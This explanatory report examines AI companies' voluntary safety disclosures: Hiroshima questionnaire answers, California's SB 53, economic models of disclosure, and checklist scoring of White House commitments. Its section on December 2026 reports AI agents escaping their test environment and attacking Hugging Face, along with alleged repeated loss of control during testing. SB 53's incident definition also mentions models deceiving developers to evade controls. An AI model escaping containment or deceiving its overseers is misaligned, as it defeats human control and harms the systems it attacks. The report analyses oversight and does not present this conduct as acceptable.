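# How much substance voluntary AI safety reports contain, and how to tell evidence from assertion

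## What companies publish about AI safety and what would support it

Companies that build advanced AI systems publish accounts of how they look for dangerous abilities in their models, test their safeguards and protect the models from theft. A self-report is an organisation's public account of its own AI safety or security practices. The company usually decides what goes into it, and often nobody outside the company has checked it before publication. Regulators, customers and researchers still rely on self-reports because the test logs, unreleased models and internal memos stay inside the company.

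Self-reports come in several kinds:

- Answers to the Hiroshima questionnaire, a voluntary reporting framework that grew out of the G7's Hiroshima AI Process and that the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, has run since February 2025.
- Model reports, which a developer publishes with a model to describe its abilities, tests and safeguards. Companies call them model cards or system cards.
- Safety frameworks, the policies in which a company states which dangerous abilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them.
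- Risk reports, in which a company argues from evidence how large a given risk from its models is.
- Survey replies, which companies send to outside groups that rate or compare them.
- AI passages in annual reports, where listed companies describe their business and its risks to investors.

Different evidence could support each kind of document. A model report describes tests that have already happened, so the company could publish the method and results with it. A safety framework is mostly a set of promises, so the evidence for it comes later, from what the company does when a model crosses one of the framework's thresholds. The Hiroshima answers mix the two. Organisations filed 25 reports in the first round, according to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, and the second version of the questionnaire widens the group to include companies that deploy or provide AI systems without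 developing them.

### Three questions to ask of a statement

Readers can ask whether a company's statement about safety is specific, whether the company gives evidence for it, whether someone else can check it, and whether anyone has. It helps to keep these questions separate because the answer can be yes to one and no to the next.

A statement is generic, or boilerplate, if almost any company could publish it unchanged. It may still be true. An unsupported claim is specific enough to be true or false, but the company does not publish the evidence a reader would need to judge it. An evidenced disclosure adds the method, the result and the reasoning that connects them to the conclusion. A statement is verifiable if someone can check it without taking the company's word, whether or not anyone has done so.

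The three answers below are invented, as is the company that gives them. Suppose a questionnaire asks about red-teaming, which means deliberate attempts to make a system fail or do harm in order to find its weaknesses. A generic answer might read:

> We conduct rigorous red-teaming with internal and external experts before every major release, and we use what we learn to strengthen our safeguards.

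Short of discovering that the company did no red-teaming at all, nobody could show this to be false. The company alone decides what counts as rigorous and which releases are major. A specific but unsupported answer looks like this:

> Before we released the model in March, we gave twelve outside biologists six weeks to try to get its help making a dangerous pathogen. None succeeded.

This one could be false, which is already an improvement. But a reader cannot tell what would have counted as success, whether the biologists attacked the version that customers now use, or whether each of them spent an hour on it or a hundred. Twelve biologists who had never tried to get round an AI system's safeguards might well fail against weak ones. Now an evidenced answer:

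> Twelve outside biologists, five of whom had broken the safeguards of earlier models, spent 40 hours each attacking the version we released, with its safeguards on. They worked from 50 requests we had written in advance. Three virologists from outside the project checked the replies for any useful step that textbooks leave out, and found one in the replies to four requests. After we retrained the filter, one of the 50 requests still got through on a second attempt. We conclude that the safeguards stop casual attempts, but not that they would stop a well-funded group, which would have months rather than days.

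This answer is less flattering than the previous one but more useful, because a reader can question it. It reports one success in only 50 requests. If those requests are representative of all the requests an attacker might try, the true success rate could be anywhere from close to zero to about one in ten. A reader can also ask why the company stopped at 50, or whether the biologists tried the same wording twice.

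The third question is still open, though, because everything in the evidenced answer, including the four failures, rests on the company's word. That would change if an outside evaluator (a person or organization, not employed by the developer, that tests its models or reviews its claims) had the requests and full transcripts, regraded the replies and published its own count. A long, numerical answer that looks candid can still be wrong, and a company that does careful work may give a vague one. The questions therefore help readers judge how much they can learn from a statement, not how safe the company is.

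Much real documentation resembles the first invented answer. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models whose weights (the numbers a model learns in training) anyone can download. Of these, 498 had a model card and 376 had fields specific to safety. Yet the safety sections often relied on disclaimers such as "may generate harmful content", without describing a test protocol, the failures the developer had seen, or the kinds of attack that defeat the safeguards. The amount of safety vocabulary in a card depended largely on which company had written it, while the model's popularity explained less than one per cent of the variation.

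Those counts come from keyword searches, so they show only that a card mentions a subject. For example, 256 cards contained a term related to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear subjects, but one such word was enough for a card to be counted. The sample also mixes small and large models, so the percentages are not a reliable guide to the biggest developers' system cards, which are often far longer.

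### Why a company may say little

Economists have studied a general version of this problem since the early 1980s. They call a message cheap talk when the sender gives up nothing by sending it and nobody can check it. In *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel modelled an informed sender whose interests only partly match those of the person who will act on the message. Such a sender can convey at most a coarse statement, not an exact figure. Readers who know that the sender wants to look better will discount any figure they see, the sender will inflate the figure to offset the discount, and exact figures will end up carrying no meaning.

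A small example shows how coarse these statements must be. Suppose a model's safety is scored from 0 to 100, every score is equally likely as far as readers know, and the company wants readers to believe the model is 10 points safer than it is. The company can then send at most two informative messages, roughly "below 30" and "above 30". Readers will guess 15 if they see the first and 65 if they see the second. A company whose model scores exactly 30 wants them to guess 40, midway between the two guesses, so it has no reason to prefer either message. Companies with lower scores choose the first message, and those with higher scores choose the second. If the company wants readers to overestimate safety by 25 points or more, they learn nothing from its statements. On this account, boilerplate need not come from laziness or bad faith, because vague language may be about all that readers can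 believe when nobody can check a statement and false ones go unpunished.

When statements can be checked, readers can also learn from a company's silence. Sanford Grossman, in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (1981), and Paul Milgrom, in *Good News and Bad News* (1981), considered a seller who may stay silent but cannot lie, because buyers can verify what the seller discloses or a court will punish a falsehood. On the same scale, if every company kept silent, readers would assume the average, 50, so every company above 50 would gain by publishing its score. Once those have published, the silent ones average 25, so companies between 25 and 50 now gain by publishing too. The reasoning repeats until only the worst company has nothing to gain. Readers should therefore take silence as close to the worst possible news.

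Two later papers show where this argument fails. In *Discretionary Disclosure* (1983), Robert Verrecchia assumed that a company loses something by publishing, perhaps because rivals learn from what it publishes. If the loss is equivalent to 10 points, the process stops at 20. Readers assume that the silent companies, which lie between 0 and 20, average 10, so a company at 20 would gain 10 points by publishing and lose the same amount. If the loss is 30 points, every company below 60 stays silent, including some that are better than average.

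Ronald Dye, in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985), assumed that disclosure is free but that readers cannot tell whether a company has the information. Suppose one company in four has never run the test, and that these companies would score 50 on average. The silent group then contains them and the companies that ran the test and disliked the result. In equilibrium, companies that scored below about 33 stay silent and those that scored higher publish. A company that scored 20 benefits from silence because readers cannot distinguish it from one that never ran the test, and so assume its score is higher than it is.

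The numbers are only illustrative, and nobody has measured how much such disclosure harms AI developers. But both of the later conditions seem to fit them rather well. Publishing the details of a test can harm a company in several ways, and outsiders often don't know whether a company tested for a particular danger. That makes "we did not test for this" surprisingly informative. It also makes standard questionnaires useful even when nobody verifies the answers, because a blank where everyone else has answered is easier to notice than a subject a company never raised.

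Some of the reasons companies withhold details are legitimate. A detailed description of how a company guards its model weights would help a thief. The exact requests that got past a biological-weapons filter would help someone who wants to repeat them, and a list of the laboratory tasks a model does well might help that person decide where to begin. Training methods and the tools built around a model can be trade secrets. Published test questions can also end up in the training data of later models, and the test then stops measuring what it did.

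None of these reasons justifies withholding everything about a test. In the invented example, the company could keep all 50 requests secret and still publish how many there were, how many got through and who graded the replies. It could also show the requests to an outside evaluator under a confidentiality agreement. Readers can assess an omission if the company states what it left out and why. Otherwise, like Dye, they can't tell whether the company is withholding information or has none to give.

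### What California's SB 53 requires

Some of this reporting is no longer voluntary. California's Senate Bill 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. New York and Illinois have since enacted similar laws, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a think tank. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the think tank CSIS, identifies these as New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's S.B. 315. The European Union's AI Act also imposes disclosure duties, starting at a lower threshold of computing power. Hiroshima answers and survey replies remain voluntary. Listed companies must file annual reports, but they have considerable freedom in what they write there about AI.

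The California legislature explains in SB 53 that it acted because, although the major developers already published safety frameworks, "not all developers are providing reporting that is consistent and sufficient". The act, which AGORA's archive of AI laws reproduces as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), applies to "frontier developers", those who have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations, including later fine-tuning. The heavier duties fall on "large" frontier developers, whose revenue, combined with that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year.

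| What the developer must produce | Who owes it | Who sees it |
|---|---|---|
| A safety framework, with a review at least once a year | Large frontier developers | The public |
| A transparency report with basic facts about each new or substantially modified model, such as its release date and intended uses | All frontier developers | The public |
| Summaries, in that report, of catastrophic-risk assessments, their results and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement | Large frontier developers | The public |
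| Summaries of assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule | Large frontier developers | The state's Office of Emergency Services |
| Reports of critical safety incidents, within 15 days of discovery, with faster notice to an appropriate authority where death or serious injury is imminent | All frontier developers | The Office of Emergency Services or, in imminent danger, an authority such as the police |

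A company can meet the duty to publish a transparency report with a model card or system card that contains the required information. The framework must describe the company's approach to ten matters, including the thresholds at which it considers an ability dangerous, its safeguards, its use of outside assessors, the security of unreleased weights and the risks of using its own models internally. If the company materially changes the framework, it must publish the new version with a justification within 30 days.

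"Catastrophic risk" here means only a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human oversight, or a model's escape from the control of its developer or user. These provisions mostly don't cover a company's statements about bias, privacy or child safety.

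No frontier developer may make a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. Large developers also may not make such statements about whether they follow their own frameworks. The rule exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable under the circumstances. Companies may redact published material when necessary to protect trade secrets, their cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe the character of each redaction and justify it, as far as the reason for secrecy allows, and keep the unredacted text for five years.

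Only the Attorney General can sue for the civil penalty, which is at most $1 million per violation. The ban on false statements also covers smaller frontier developers, but the penalty applies only to large ones. For the smallest company in the "large" class, $1 million is about 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, amendments to the bill cut the maximum penalty from $10 million, added the good-faith exemption, and took risk assessments of internally used models out of public view.

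Of the three questions, the act helps most with the first. A large developer must address each of the ten matters, so readers can see what it omits, and it violates the act if it fails to comply with its own framework. But the act sets no minimum level of detail, and a precise promise is easier to break than a vague one. The rule on false statements also favors vague wording, since a prosecutor would struggle to prove that red-teaming was not "rigorous". A cautious lawyer might well advise a company to write less. For evidence, the act requires summaries of assessments and results. It encourages but does not require companies to match the industry's best practice.

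People disagree about how far SB 53 goes in checking companies' claims. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which the legislators cited, recommended a "trust but verify" approach. In *Trust but Verify*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) describe SB 53 as letting companies design their own practices while empowering government bodies to verify their claims. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group ARI, objects that the state has no systematic way to verify compliance and will have to depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* objects that the act requires no independent audit and so yields "disclosure of intentions".

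The text of the act supports the critics on routine checking. It contains no power to inspect a company and does not require one to admit outside evaluators; a large developer need only disclose how far it involved them. The act does protect employees who work on these risks and report a serious danger or a violation. It also provides for an anonymous reporting channel inside each large company and confidential filings to the state. These measures may expose a false statement, but the public is unlikely to learn from them whether an ordinary statement is true.

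### The position in December 2026

The duties to publish are in force. National Law Review's *California's SB 53* (2026) adds that the state will begin to publish anonymised yearly summaries of incidents and whistleblower reports by January 2027. In the first prominent incident, in July 2026, AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped their test environment and attacked Hugging Face. Pho's *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (2026) reports that, according to state officials, the attack did not meet the act's threshold for a report. The act's definition of a reportable incident helps explain why. An intrusion that injures nobody and does less than $1 billion in damage can qualify only if the model deceived its developer to get round its controls, outside a test designed to provoke that behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially increased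 catastrophic risk.

California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI anyway, as Johnson (2026) reported in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*. The caption of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair-competition and nuisance statutes. Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled the public by assuring it that models were tested in secure environments under robust monitoring, and that the company broke its own internal policies. He also alleges that OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The state has yet to prove these allegations. But if the figure is right, nobody could have worked it out from OpenAI's public assurances, and it took a state investigation to reveal it.

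Legislators have started to address the lack of outside checking. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) reports that Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1 on the first day of California's new session in December. The bill would have state-assigned evaluators oversee large frontier developers. A second bill, SB 27, would require developers to publish monthly figures, subject to independent verification, on how they divide their computing power between reducing risk, research and serving customers. Neither bill is law. In Washington, a bipartisan discussion draft would override, for three years after enactment, state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models, but nobody has formally introduced it.

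## Answers to the Hiroshima AI Process questionnaire, read side by side

Every organisation that fills in the Hiroshima questionnaire answers the same questions, so readers can compare the answers side by side. Under SB 53, each developer writes its own framework in its own format.

The G7 governments began the Hiroshima AI Process at their summit in May 2023, and that December they adopted a voluntary code of conduct with 11 actions for developers of advanced AI. They later asked the OECD for a way to monitor whether companies apply the code, and the OECD piloted the questionnaire in summer 2024.

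### The first version

The first version, the OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct*, has 39 questions in seven parts. The parts cover how an organisation identifies risks; how it manages them and secures its systems; what it publishes about those systems; how it governs itself and handles incidents; how it labels AI-made content; what safety research it funds; and what it does for society. Every question has a free-text field with no length limit, except for a yes-or-no question on whether the organisation uses incident reports to identify risks.

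Some questions cover much more than others. The one on information security has five sub-questions, including how the company protects unreleased model weights and whether it has a programme to detect insider threats. A company can answer all five in a single paragraph or even a sentence.

At the end, the company ticks a box to confirm that its answers are accurate and truthful to the best of its knowledge. According to the OECD's *Frequently Asked Questions*, OECD staff then check that the organisation is based in an eligible country, that it has answered every question and that its links work. They do not assess the substance, so an answer that consists of a single working link passes. The OECD may ask for unpublished supporting information, and it may remove a company from its list of participants if the report proves inaccurate or the company acts out of line with it, but nobody is responsible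 for finding out whether either has happened.

### What the 24 reports contained

*The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) is the fullest outside study of the answers. ("HAIP" is short for the Hiroshima AI Process.) The researchers, from the Brookings Institution, a think tank, and the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, read the 24 reports that organisations had filed by late November 2025; a 25th, from Infosys, came out that December. They also collected 110 survey responses and interviewed designers of the framework, people working in civil society, and staff at large developers and deployers.

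Nine of the 24 organisations were Japanese and seven American. Eighteen had at least 250 employees and three had fewer than ten. The group included Microsoft, several telecoms operators and a South Korean preparatory school, so some variation in the answers was bound to come from differences between the organisations. Several organisations marked questions "not applicable", and firms that build on other companies' models often could not see how their suppliers had tested those models.

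The reports range from 9 to 60 pages. In Bogen and colleagues' table of submissions, the longest is Microsoft's and the shortest is from Data Privacy and AI, a tiny German consultancy. Half are 17 pages or less, which is not much room to answer 39 questions, some with several parts.

Companies answering the same question were often describing different things. Thirteen reports covered practices across the whole company, ten mixed company policy with documentation of specific models, and one was mainly about specific models. Eight organisations wrote as developers and six as deployers (organisations that put AI systems to use), while the rest mixed the two or did something else. If one company describes how it tests a particular model and another describes its general testing policy, a reader can't tell from their answers which company tests more.

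About a third of the reports relied on cross-references to the organisation's own earlier answers, and a third linked extensively to outside pages. Some organisations used links to add detail to their answers, while others gave links instead of answers. Replacing answers with links makes it hard to compare companies. It also makes it hard to follow one company over time, because the company can change the linked page at any time.

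Bogen and colleagues found that most of the answers that did have content were high-level and difficult to verify, even when they were fairly detailed compared with the others. Most organisations didn't clearly separate measures they had already put in place from those they were piloting or planning. They described red-teaming programmes and safety evaluations but rarely gave error rates, benchmark scores or other figures that would let a reader judge whether the programmes worked.

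The study also has weaknesses. The researchers recruited survey respondents through LinkedIn, mailing lists and Slack channels, so the survey is a poor guide to opinion across the AI field. They publish counts for some features of the reports but don't explain how they decided that an answer was "high-level", and another reader might judge differently. Google, Microsoft and Amazon, which all filed reports, donate to Brookings, and one author had taken a job at Amazon Web Services by the time the study came out. Any bias from those ties would probably favor the companies, but the study's findings on this point are critical of them.

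### Why well-resourced developers sometimes wrote less

Bogen and colleagues found that the companies with the most staff and the most safety research did not always give the most detailed answers, a result they call paradoxical. Some developers of foundation models (large general-purpose models that other products build on) wrote at length about their governance, but relied on their own published documents and stayed vague about how their policies work in practice. Others gave short, uniform answers that pointed to their websites. Smaller developers often gave detailed answers about risk assessment and testing, though they had little to report about governance.

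The researchers' explanation is that companies under intense public scrutiny prefer to "curate transparency through managed documentation ecosystems". In other words, they would rather send readers to their own websites, model reports and safety frameworks, where they control the wording. A company may also have an innocent reason to do this. If it has just published a long model report, linking to it saves work and avoids having two accounts of the same test that may become inconsistent.

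This finding is more tentative than the page counts or the 13-10-1 split. The study does not name the developers it has in mind or measure how detailed each report is. The finding also does not apply to every large company, since the study describes enterprise technology firms as having filed comprehensive technical documentation. The length of a report does not settle how much detail it contains, either. Anthropic's report has 10 pages, Google's 28, OpenAI's 30 and Microsoft's 60.

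### Four answers about red-teaming

Question 1c asks companies how they test, for example by red-teaming, whether a model or system is fit to move beyond development. The table compares the answers of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, each from that company's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025).

| Company | What it wrote | Test results in the answer | What an outsider could check |
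|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | One sentence that sends the reader to a section of its Transparency Hub, a part of its website | None | Whatever the linked page contains at the time |
| Google | Names two internal red teams, describes AI agents trained to find weaknesses in other AI systems, and lists public hacking events and rewards for outside researchers | None | That the public events and reward programmes exist |
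| OpenAI | More than 100 outside testers of GPT-4o, who spoke 45 languages between them and came from 29 countries; also names government institutes and independent labs that tested its models | None, but links to two system cards | The system cards, and the named testers' own accounts |
| Microsoft | Explains which products its independent AI Red Team tests, which ones product teams test themselves, and how it automates some attacks | None; only figures for the popularity of a testing tool | The tool, which Microsoft has made public |

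All four companies sent their answers in April 2025. Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft have since filed new reports, so the table shows how companies answered the first questionnaire, not what they disclose today.

Of the four, OpenAI gave the most specific numbers, and they could be proven false, for example if only 40 people had tested GPT-4o. But the figures measure effort, like the twelve biologists in the invented answer in the previous section. They don't show how many attacks worked, how serious the successful ones were, or whether OpenAI changed anything as a result. The testers also had "various snapshots of the model at different stages of training", so the answer doesn't show how much testing the released version received. The system card that OpenAI links to may answer some of this, in which case the evidence is in the model report and the questionnaire only points to it.

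Microsoft's answer is mostly about process, but part of it is informative. Its AI Red Team, which is independent of the product teams, handles the models and products that Microsoft designates as high risk. For everything else, the team that built the product generally does the red-teaming by hand, and Microsoft reviews the work before launch. This claim is specific and not especially flattering, because developers who test their own product have reasons to go easy on it. In its answer to the previous question, Microsoft also describes a system in which one AI model plays the attacker and another grades the replies. Staff compare these grades with those of human reviewers, but Microsoft does not report how often the two agree, so a reader can't tell how far to trust the automated grades.

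Google's answer to 1c reads most like boilerplate, although the team names are specific to Google. Its answer to 1f, the question on outside expertise, is more useful. Google wrote that outside groups designed their own tests of Gemini 1.5, and that some worked on them full-time while others gave one or two days a week. Google did not name the groups or report what they found. None of the other three companies reported working time in its answers to these two questions. OpenAI answered 1f with "Yes" and a reference back to 1c.

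Of Anthropic's 39 answers, 36 refer to the Transparency Hub, and most of those contain nothing else. The hub and the system card it links to may hold more results than the other three answers combined, so the table doesn't show that Anthropic disclosed the least about its testing. But relying on the hub makes the report nearly useless for comparison, and a reader who wants to know what Anthropic disclosed in April 2025 also needs an archived copy of the website.

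One of Anthropic's few direct answers makes a bolder claim than anything in the longer reports' answers on red-teaming. Question 3a asks which of several kinds of information the company publishes, including red-teaming results and evaluations of risks to human rights. Anthropic replied that "all of the information listed" was in its public documentation. It supported this only with a link, but anyone could check the documents for anything missing. So a short answer without evidence can still be easier to check than a long description of internal procedures.

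The answers on secure testing (2c) are more generic. Google wrote that "testing is performed in appropriately secured environments" on its own infrastructure, under its own security framework. OpenAI wrote that its testing occurs in environments that "meet high security standards", with restricted access, audit logs and monitoring. Fifteen months later, OpenAI's agents escaped from their test environment. The escape does not show that the 2025 answer was false, because the environment may have been a different one and "high security standards" does not identify a specific standard that the escape could have breached. Readers could not estimate from the answer how likely such an escape was, either before the incident or after it.

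### How the questions invited generic answers

Bogen and colleagues partly blame the questionnaire. They write that many of its questions take some form of "Does your organization do X?" and do not draw out what the company does. The clearest case is question 1d, on incident reports, which has only a yes-or-no field. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI all answered "yes". Google also explained its answer in the comment box at the end of the section.

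But a count of the 39 questions suggests that this is only part of the explanation. Twenty-one open with "how", "what", "when" or "describe". The other 18 open with "does", "is" or "are", but 11 of those also ask for details or examples, so a company could fully answer only seven with a yes or a no. Companies gave generic answers to open questions too. Bogen and colleagues' own example is privacy, where companies mostly reported that they had policies but revealed little about what these involve. Yet the main privacy question, 2f, asks *how* the organisation protects privacy and stops its systems from revealing confidential data.

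Two other features of the questions probably matter more. They are about the organisation rather than a particular model or test, and a company with dozens of products can hardly describe its testing in one answer without being general. They also ask about practices, and none of the 39 asks for a test result. Question 3a comes closest, but it only asks which kinds of results the company publishes elsewhere. A company could therefore answer every question fully and honestly without giving any evidence that its safeguards work. Bogen and colleagues similarly write that the OECD designed the framework to document and compare approaches, not to evaluate how effective they are.

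A question that asked for evidence might read like this:

> For the most capable model you released in the past year, how many times did testers try to get dangerous help from it, how many attempts succeeded, which version did they attack, and who judged the replies?

"We conduct rigorous red-teaming" clearly does not answer that question. A company could still decline to answer, perhaps for good reasons, but readers would then know that it had declined.

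Bogen and colleagues recommend a milder change, which would keep open questions but add structured ones, quantitative measures, worked examples of good answers, and sub-questions such as whether a company explains how it ranks risks "(not just claiming it exists)". They would also have companies identify which parts of a report have been independently audited, by whom, when, and with what findings. They warn that asking for too much could drive away smaller companies, which is a real constraint on a voluntary scheme.

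### The OECD's reading and the Tokyo interviews

The OECD assessed nearly the same documents more favourably. In September 2025 it published *How are AI developers managing risks?* (Perset and Fialho Esposito, 2025), an analysis of 20 reports. The press release (OECD, 2025) said that leading developers were "taking significant steps to make their systems more robust and secure". *G7 AI transparency reporting*, the OECD's summary of the findings, lists layered safeguards, AI-assisted testing, thresholds that trigger extra precautions for highly capable models, and growing investment in safety research. It also says that larger technology firms demonstrate more advanced evaluation frameworks.

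The summary includes some negative findings. Few organisations had adopted technical tools such as watermarks for AI-made content, cooperation with civil society was less developed than with governments and universities, and the reports were sometimes hard to compare. In *A hint of an AI ‘Brussels effect’?*, a comment for the news service MLex, Hersey (2025) considered wide variation one of the analysis's main findings and attributed it partly to the unstructured form.

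The two readings differ mostly because they address different questions. The OECD asked which practices companies report, so it counts a statement like "we red-team our models before release" as one more company that does red-teaming. Bogen and colleagues asked whether a reader could compare or verify the statement, and for that purpose it is worth very little. The two readings can both be right, but a summary of reported practices is not a finding about actual ones. The documents can support the statement that many organisations report using red-teaming. They cannot establish that developers are making their systems more secure, because the OECD had not tested the systems.

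Claims about trends need even more caution. *Shaping trustworthy AI*, an earlier OECD post on the first 19 reports, concluded that transparency about the limitations and risks of AI systems "is increasing". This may well be true, but a first round of reports cannot show an increase, because there was no earlier round to compare it with.

The OECD also differs from an outside reader because it built the questionnaire and needs companies to keep volunteering. It therefore has good reason to thank the companies that took part and little reason to embarrass them. *A milestone in international AI transparency*, its announcement of the first reports, called the scheme "unprecedented", which is true in the sense that no international body had put the same safety questions to so many AI companies before.

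The third study, *Preliminary Insights and Recommendations for HAIP Reporting Framework* (Ema, Kudo and Jitsuzumi, 2025), from the University of Tokyo, draws on interviews with 11 of the participants. Slides from the University of Tokyo (2025) identify seven Japanese companies (Fujitsu, KDDI, NEC, NTT, Preferred Networks, Rakuten and SoftBank) and four American ones (Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Salesforce). The interviews help explain why the companies answered as they did. The researchers' post on the OECD's website, *The HAIP Reporting Framework*, describes five audiences the companies had in mind: international bodies, policymakers, business partners, the general public and their own employees. A report for job-seeking students needs different details from one for a regulator. Companies were also unsure how much to disclose, and whether to write about particular models or about company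 policy.

Many interviewees valued preparing the report as much as the report itself, because it made legal, technical and other departments agree on terms and on who was responsible for what. Bogen and colleagues also found internal benefits of this kind. These benefits are a real argument for the scheme, though readers can't see them in the published answers. But the evidence for them is what participants told researchers, and the interviewees did not include companies that abandoned the questionnaire or never started it.

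### The objection to ranking

On 3 June 2025 the Tokyo researchers discussed their findings with reporting companies and related organisations and presented a draft system for scoring the reports. Several participants strongly objected, fearing that simple rankings would distort incentives, discourage companies from taking part and lead them to report for show. The researchers concluded that companies should be recognised for the effort of taking part, and that any evaluation should be qualitative and take account of context. The OECD also reported strong opposition to ranking among participants, who thought it "could penalise honesty and deter participation".

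The objection is self-interested, since it comes largely from companies that would be ranked, but it has some merit. Suppose one company reports that 4 of 50 dangerous requests got past its safeguards, and another writes only that its safeguards are robust. A careless scorer would rank the second company higher. The first would then learn to write like the second or stop reporting, which it could do without penalty because the scheme is voluntary.

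That is mainly an argument against scoring companies on how safe they *appear*. If a scorer instead gave credit for a published method, a result or an admitted failure, the first company would come out ahead. The lack of comparison also hurts companies that report carefully. Bogen and colleagues note that a company with better practices than its rivals gains little from saying so if outsiders cannot tell the difference, and that companies with gaps may resist comparison for that reason. The published reports are open to everyone, so participants can keep the OECD from ranking them but cannot stop others from doing so.

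### What version 2.0 changed

The OECD launched version 2.0 of the questionnaire on 28 May 2026, after a pilot with organisations from seven countries. The OECD (2026) describes it as simpler and more structured, especially for small and medium-sized companies. Microsoft, which is among the companies that answer the questionnaire, has said that it worked with the informal task force that developed the new version, IT Brief Australia reported.

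The OECD's new form, the *Hiroshima AI Process Voluntary Reporting Framework V2.0*, deals with several of the problems in the first round. Organisations now state at the start whether they are answering as model developers, application developers, deployers or some combination, and each question is marked with the roles it applies to. Many questions have tick boxes followed by a written explanation. The question on finding risks, for example, lists 17 practices. Internal and independent third-party red-teaming have separate boxes, and a company must also state whether a national AI safety or security institute was involved. New boxes cover the risks of AI agents, which act with some independence, and the risks that arise when several agents interact.

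Some of the written questions are also more specific. Companies must state who has the authority to deploy a model, what evidence that person needs, and which safeguards must be in place first. They must also explain how they decide when a severe risk becomes "unreasonable", or what they do instead if they have no formal threshold.

The boxes make answers much easier to compare. A tick is also harder to explain away than an adjective, because a company that ticks "independent third-party red teaming" when no third party did any has made a false statement. But ticking a box takes no effort and gives readers little information. A company that hired an outside firm for two days to test one minor product could tick the same box as one that gave several expert groups months with its most capable model.

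The first ten questions, which cover risk assessment, secure testing, intellectual property and privacy, still do not ask for test results. Companies can list the metrics they use without giving the values. The questions also do not ask who the independent red-teamers were, how long they worked or what they found, which are the main things Bogen and colleagues wanted to know about audits. The instructions limit the field for tools and metrics to those "currently in use", which helps a little to separate practice from plans, but the list of practices has no such limit. A company can still answer for the whole organisation without naming a model, and the OECD still does not verify the answers.

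By the launch, more than 50 organisations had pledged to report. By late November 2026 the OECD's list showed 35 new reports, 16 of them from organisations that had taken part in the first round. Amazon, SoftBank and Mistral AI were among those that had pledged a report but did not yet have a new one on the list. The OECD plans to analyse the reports it received by 1 September, and for the first time it can compare them with an earlier round. Because the format has changed, it will be hard to tell whether any improvement in the answers comes from better practices or better questions.

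## Scoring companies against checklists of public evidence

Several groups outside the OECD do rank AI companies. They write a rubric, which is a list of criteria with rules for scoring a company on each, and then search public documents for evidence that the company meets them. A single score per company is useful because few people have time to read 16 companies' policies, system cards and blog posts. But each score depends on dozens of small decisions about what counts as evidence, some of them debatable.

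### From a promise to a mark

In 2023 the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments on AI from 15 companies, and Apple signed up in July 2024. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored all 16 companies on each.

One indicator concerns employees who might steal a model's weights. The companies had promised a "robust insider threat detection program", as strong as the protection they give their most valuable trade secrets. Outsiders can't see whether a programme is robust, so the researchers dropped that word and the comparison with trade secrets. Their criterion requires only that a company have an insider threat detection programme "in relation to their models or AI services", which they could check from documents. They then searched, by hand and with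 an AI search tool, for evidence that the company itself had published by 31 December 2024. They ignored leaks, press reports and outside analysis.

| Company | What the researchers found | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Its safety framework indicates that an insider risk programme exists | 1 |
| Nvidia | It sells related services, but does not clearly disclose that it uses them itself | 0 |
| Amazon | Nothing specific to its flagship model, Nova | 0 |
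| OpenAI | Nothing | 0 |
| Palantir | Not a developer of frontier models, so it gets the mark by default | 1 |

The other 11 companies also got 0. Anthropic's statement is specific enough that it could be false, but a company can earn the point without evidence of how its programme works or whether it has ever caught anyone. A programme that an outside auditor had inspected would earn the same one point. Palantir got its point without any supporting document.

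Some of the rubric's criteria are stricter than others. Amazon got a mark for internal red-teaming because it wrote that its staff do it, but it got none for reporting on adversarial testing because it described its red-teaming methods without giving the results. A checklist can therefore separate an unsupported claim from one backed by evidence if the criterion requires a result.

Two researchers independently scored every company on every indicator and agreed on 363 of the 480 marks, or 76 per cent. If they had assigned marks by coin toss, they would have agreed on about 240. All the researchers discussed the other 117 marks until they reached a decision. They blame many of the disagreements on the vague wording of the commitments, which include "protecting children" and "advancing privacy". They published a reason for each mark, so readers who disagree with one can change it and recalculate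 the score.

### What the White House study found

OpenAI came first with 25 of the 30 marks, or 83 per cent. Anthropic got 80 per cent, Google 77 and Microsoft 73. Apple came last with 13 per cent, but it had signed less than six months before the cut-off, while the others had signed more than 15 months before. Wang and colleagues give the average as 52 per cent in the published abstract and 53 per cent in a longer version of the paper.

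The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, took the top six places. They averaged 74 per cent, compared with 41 per cent for the other ten companies. Forum membership largely accounted for two of the 30 marks, both for sharing information, but that explains only a small part of the gap.

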